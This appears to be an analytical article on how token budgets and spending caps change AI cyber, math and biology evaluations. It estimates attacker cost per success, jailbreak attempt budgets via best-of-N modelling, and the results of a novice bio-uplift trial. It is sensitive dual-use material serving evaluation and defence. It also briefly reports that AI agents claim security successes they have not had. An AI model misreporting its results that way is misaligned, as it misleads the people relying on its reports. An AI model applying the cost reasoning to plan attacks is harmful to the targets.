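| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
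| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Grading errors make the HealthBench result less certain. An answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38. In a check against two stronger graders, the original grader's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of submissions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because about as many scores were too low. That is true of an average, but when only the best of ten attempts counts, a single overestimate can turn a failure into a success.

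Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Long attempts may be less useful for open-ended tasks, where a solution can always be improved. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents improve quickly on such tasks at first, then slow down until independent attempts with the same number of tokens do better than one long attempt. Past human contestants showed no such slowdown. In a July note, METR (2026) also assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's on most current tasks, but says this could change.

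### Cybersecurity tasks and The Last Ones

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, had already found large effects of the compute budget in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual, while older models gained less.

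The success rate on AISI's tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens to reach 55%.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. RAND's amateur attacker, with up to $1,000, could pay for about 100 average runs. Evaluators spend more because they have to repeat many tasks several times with every model. AISI and Irregular also used the cost per success to look for a sensible budget. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

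According to Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, the number of tokens needed to solve a particular task varies relatively little between attempts on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on that task therefore rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets. Because this range can differ from task to task, the average across a set of tasks can rise smoothly even if the model doesn't improve gradually on each one. An evaluator who sees a particular attack fail repeatedly at 10 million tokens therefore can't conclude much about whether it would succeed at 50 million.

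The Last Ones is an example of a task with a high minimum token budget. It simulates a company network in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between computers, to extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

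In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure which is better, but either result shows that a complete attack is possible.

Evaluators can also measure partial progress by counting the steps a model completes. McFadyen and colleagues found that this count levelled off before 100 million tokens for both the oldest and the newest model they compared. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its abilities after relatively few steps, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps when it levelled off. A plateau alone therefore does not show that a model is harmless.

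### How the cap changes the trend

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model has a given chance of success. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the results on tasks of different lengths. A common form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

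AISI estimated 80% horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks under different token caps. At the frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The larger cap also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. To see why a cap can slow apparent progress, suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no model's measured horizon can exceed 2.5 hours. If one model can handle two-hour tasks and its successor can handle ten-hour tasks, the measured improvement is at most 25%, although the real one is fivefold.

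AISI had previously estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the 60% figure covers a shorter period.

A two-hour horizon still reasonably describes what the frontier model can do with 2.5 million tokens, but it is misleading as a limit for attackers who can use more. As the price per token falls, an attacker with a fixed amount of money can also buy more tokens and reach a longer horizon with the same model.

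The 14-hour figure applies to narrow cybersecurity tasks, not to any 14 hours of an intruder's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons probably vary greatly between fields, and that its own tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are much tidier than most real work.

### What larger budgets found in mathematics

Formal mathematics can give a model feedback without inflating its measured capability, because a computer can check a proof without knowing the answer in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model got one attempt per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and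 the other models solved none.

An accident with the prices shows how much Astra's score depended on the limit. OpenAI had not yet published them, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore continued until they had cost $545 to $572. Its two official solutions cost $218 and $247, and it found a third for $405, which does not count towards the score. With a limit of $200, Astra would have solved none of the conjectures, and with $410 it would have solved three. (This assumes that it would have worked in the same way. Its budget display showed only about half of what it had really spent.)

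Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, because the number of attempts, the budgets and the scaffolds varied.

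| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the larger limit clearly mattered. Luck mattered too, since two of these problems were solved in only one of three attempts. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The larger limit also often failed to produce a solution, as all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed.

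Those failures did not show that AI could not solve the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

### How large a budget is large enough?

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more tokens. Below such a budget, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it ran out of tokens. An evaluator can find the minimum only by testing with more tokens than that, and has to repeat the search for each new model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, finds that performance plateaus as the budget grows in every release period it covers, but that the largest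 useful budget has increased over time.

A plateau can also result from the rules of the test. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit would not have helped those attempts, but a prompt that led the model to try something different might have.

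Evaluators could save money by using runs with small token budgets to forecast results at larger ones. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of tasks with one million tokens, 16% with two million and 22% with four million. If it keeps gaining six points per doubling, it will solve about 44% with 50 million. This forecast assumes that enough of the remaining tasks become solvable between four and 50 million tokens. An evaluator could check this by estimating how many tokens each unsolved task needs from the time humans take to complete it, although the estimates for individual tasks would be rough. If the evaluation is a single long attack that the model has not yet completed, there is no trend in success rate to extrapolate, and the evaluator has to rely on partial progress.

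The gains from larger token budgets may also stop sooner in other fields. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains at high token budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that 14 million additional tokens raised the average score by only 0.3 points. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that more tokens do not necessarily make agents better at coding, and cites research in which longer reasoning amplified distractions and spurious patterns. An evaluator who applied AISI's cybersecurity trend to such tasks could therefore overestimate what a larger budget would achieve.

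## What one success costs an attacker who uses AI

A bigger budget lets a model finish more tasks, but it makes each failed attempt more expensive. An attacker who can keep trying needs to know how much he will pay in total before an attempt succeeds. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this by the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p.

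In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a program that used a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 a run, so a success cost 3.81/0.017, or about $224. In a harder challenge, which involved moving between computers and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. RAND's amateur attacker, who has up to $1,000, could afford either success, even though both rates look close to zero as test scores. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the price of a success is this manageable.

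The $224 is an average, and an unlucky attacker pays more. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of at least one success | Runs needed | Budget at $3.81 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 |
| 64% | 59 | $225 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 |

An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of succeeding therefore needs a budget of about $670, three times the average cost. He will usually spend much less, because he can stop at the first success.

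The success rate is an estimate, and Irregular does not report how many runs it is based on. A rate of 1.7% could come from one success in 59 runs. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.04% to 9%, and the expected cost could be between $42 and almost $9,000.

### When every run fails

If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can't divide by the number of successes but can still set a lower bound on the expected cost of one. After n independent failures, the 95% upper limit on p described earlier, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, is about 3/n. This is because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

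If all n of an evaluator's runs fail, the chance p that a run succeeds is probably below 3/n. If each run costs c, the expected cost per success is then probably at least nc/3, a third of what the evaluator spent. After 100 failures at $10 each, for example, p is probably below 3% and the expected cost per success is probably above about $330.

To show that a success costs more than an amateur's $1,000, the evaluator has to spend about $3,000 on runs that all fail. Showing that it costs more than a criminal group's $1 million would take about $3 million on a single task. AISI reports that some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100 a run, so 100 failures on one of these would put the floor on the cost of a success at only about $3,300.

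The floor also applies only to the setup that failed, including its cap on each run. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent on an unsolved task before stopping, including on tools and human help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading models. Where no attack succeeded, its figure is a statistical floor of this kind.

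### Why the cost falls and then rises

The expected cost of one success depends on when the evaluator stops runs that have not yet succeeded. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. Five runs succeed at a cost of $2 each, ten at $4 each and five at $8 each, while the other 80 would never succeed.

| Cap on each run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $100 | – |
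| $2 | 5 | $200 | $40 |
| $4 | 15 | $390 | $26 |
| $8 | 20 | $730 | $36.50 |
| $16 | 20 | $1,370 | $68.50 |

With a cap of $1 per run, the attacker stops every run before it succeeds. Raising the cap from $2 to $4 costs another $190 and brings ten more successes, at $19 each, so the average cost per success falls. Raising it to $8 brings five more at $68 each, so the average rises again. Raising it above $8 only adds spending on runs that will never succeed.

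AISI expected this pattern and found it on difficult challenges, both its own and Irregular's. It explains that in long runs the model has often already made a fatal mistake or followed a useless lead. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several caps and finding the lowest, because a cap that is too high or too low makes an attack look more expensive than it has to be.

The lowest point estimates the least an attacker would pay on average with this model and scaffold. He might pay less with a better scaffold or by stopping hopeless runs early. With few successes, the lowest point can be partly luck, so the evaluator should check it on new runs.

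In Irregular's harder challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps, which raised the average for all runs to $40.18. If every success had come before its run reached $10, a $10 cap on each run would have cut the expected cost of one success from $965 to about $240.

### Success under a spending cap

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured success under spending caps on the 39 puzzles of Cybench. Each model attempted every puzzle three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. The models did not know about the cap, so Kassianik and colleagues could also work out how they would have performed under a lower one by cutting off the same runs earlier.

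The table shows the cost per successful run. Kassianik and colleagues give figures about three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three attempts by the number of puzzles solved in one. (The total for Claude Opus 4.8 is more than 39 runs could have cost under the cap.)

| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Cost of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
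| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.14 |

Raising the cap gave DeepSeek about 12 more successes for an extra $18.45, or about $1.54 each, which is more than four times the average cost per success at the lower cap. The lower cap therefore suits an attacker who wants the most successes for his money, but an evaluator needs the higher one to find out what the model can do. DeepSeek with a cap of $0.80 also did as well as Claude Opus 4.8 with a cap of $2.10, at a third of the cost per success.

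GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success because it refused in 106 of 117 runs, and refusing costs almost nothing. The $0.14 figure therefore covers only the few runs in which it did not refuse. After OpenAI verified the evaluators' account, the same model succeeded in 87.2% of runs, although Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed too. A verified account can itself be a resource, and a criminal may find it harder to get than a few dollars.

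### Targets of unequal difficulty

An average cost can be wrong for every target. Suppose an attack costs $10 a run and works half the time on one target in ten, but only once in 1,000 runs on the other nine. The average success rate is 5.09%, which gives an expected cost of $196 per success. But the expected cost is $20 on an easy target and $10,000 on a hard one.

The formula for repeated attempts fails for the same reason. If the success rate were 5.09% on every target, 59 attempts at each would defeat 95% of them. In the example, the same number of attempts defeats nearly all the easy targets but fewer than 6% of the hard ones, or about 15% of all targets. After the first few, most attempts are on targets much harder than average.

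An attacker who will accept any target can pick a new one at random for each run and pay an average of $196 per success. If he can recognise the easy targets, he can attack only those and pay $20 per success. An attacker who needs one particular target has to know whether it is easy or hard to estimate his cost, because the average could be far from the cost for that target.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how many attempts a jailbreak needs when some requests are harder than others. They assume that success rates across harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that the model has not answered after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success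 rate close to zero.

An evaluator can estimate α from n attempts per request and note the share u that remains unanswered. The budget at a target success rate τ, meaning the number of attempts per request needed to reach it, is then

N_τ = n × (u / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

Suppose 20% of requests remain unanswered after 100 attempts and the attacker wants to get that down to 5%. If all requests were equally hard, he would need about 186 attempts for each. With α = 0.5, he needs 100 × 4², or 1,600. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α can make the required budget modest, but their formula implies the opposite.)

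They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applied each request's observed success rate to the remaining attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates the attacker's success rate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed.

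Feng and colleagues also used 200 attempts to predict how many would be needed for a 95% success rate. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are useful, but the longest extrapolation was to less than 2.5 times the original number of attempts. A prediction for 100,000 attempts would depend much more on whether the beta distribution describes the hardest requests correctly.

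### Computation as a measure of effort

Counting attempts works badly when one kind of attempt takes much more computation than another. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding up all the arithmetic operations an attack uses. It compares this total to the "work factor" in classical security, the computational effort an attacker needs to break a system.

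Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so a model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 trillion for 1,000 tokens. If the attack also calculates gradients, each gradient calculation takes roughly twice as many operations. The total includes the operations run by any other models the attacker uses to write prompts or judge the answers.

Their main measure, C@τ, is the average computation per request at which a share τ of the attacks has succeeded. This average includes the computation used on failed attacks, so dividing it by τ gives the expected computation per success. For example, if half of the attacks succeed after an average of 100 trillion operations per request, each success takes 200 trillion operations on average.

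Unlike a price, the number of operations does not depend on the hardware or a company's discounts, and an evaluator can convert it into dollars or energy later. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harmful request on the same model, which an overall average would hide. But outsiders can't calculate the number of operations for a commercial model unless they know the model's size, and the count leaves out the attacker's own work.

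Ehghaghi and colleagues set C@τ to infinity when an attack never reaches the target rate within the budget tested. This is convenient for a table, but readers could easily mistake it for proof that the attack can't work. As with the failed runs described earlier, the evidence supports only a finite lower bound on C@τ.

### Detection and second chances

The expected cost per success is most useful when a failed attempt loses the attacker only money. Irregular recommends using it to assess criminals who try many systems and don't mind which one they get into. It is less useful for a state agency attacking one important system, because the agency may have only a few attempts before the target notices and closes the way in.

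Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, and each failed run has a probability a of alerting the owner, who then blocks the attack for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding against this target is

p / (p + a(1 − p)).

With p = 1.7% and a = 5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding against one target is about 26%, however much money he has. If the first failure always ends the attack, the chance is 1.7%. An attacker who can move on to similar targets still pays $224 per success on average, but at 26% each he uses up about four targets per success. The dollar figure is the same in both cases, so an evaluator also has to report the success rate per run.

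A defender can also make attacks unprofitable without stopping all of them. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models an attack as profitable only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. If an attack costs $224 and earns $10,000 when it succeeds, the defender has to block about 98% of attacks to remove the profit. If the attack costs $2,240, blocking about 78% is enough. The calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, which would deter some attackers at lower blocking rates.

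### Costs outside the test

Real systems often have active defences and monitoring that test systems lack, and these can make an attack less likely to succeed and more expensive. In tests, the model also gets a clear signal when it has succeeded. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that without such a signal, AI agents tend to claim successes they haven't had. If only one in 20 flaws an agent reports is real, and a person paid $50 an hour needs half an hour to check each report, checking adds $500 to the cost of a success.

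The average also leaves out the cost of getting started. If an attacker spends $20,000 building a scaffold and each success then costs $224, the first success costs $20,224, but 1,000 successes cost an average of $244. An amateur who wants a single success may therefore give up, while a criminal group hardly notices the initial expense. Kassianik and colleagues also exclude the cost of the computers that ran the agents' tools.

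The cost of a success also depends on token prices, which change. According to the blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, but charges $10 and $50 for the later Mythos 5 and 5.1. A 60% price cut would lower the $224 in Irregular's example to about $90, even if the newer model were no better at the task. Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens along with the cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Readers would still need new tests to learn whether a newer model succeeds more often.

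### Skill as a resource

An attacker can buy more attempts at a computer task, but laboratory work also takes hands-on skill. An attacker who lacks that skill needs to know how much of it AI can replace. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 153 novices with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

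Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

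The interval is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The same results can be expressed as hours of work per success. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or 148 hours. At that average, each success took roughly 2,250 hours without AI and 2,850 with it, including time spent on tasks outside the core three. Given the confidence interval, AI could have done anything from reducing the hours per success by about 60% to quadrupling them.

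AI may have helped more with individual steps. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier on average. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end happens to match that of the earlier interval, but this one describes a single task, not the whole sequence.)

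The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allowed for a single attempt at a cybersecurity task. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, which suggests that more tokens alone would not have made up for the missing skill, but the estimated effect of heavier use was also imprecise.

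Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But the models date from mid-2025, and an attacker could use newer ones, or software designed to guide him through the work.

An attacker also doesn't have to be an average novice. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI, so a group that recruits enough beginners may find a few who can do the work, and a group with money can try to hire an expert. The trial found no sign that AI's effect depended on experience, but it could test this only for growing cells, and all the participants were beginners.
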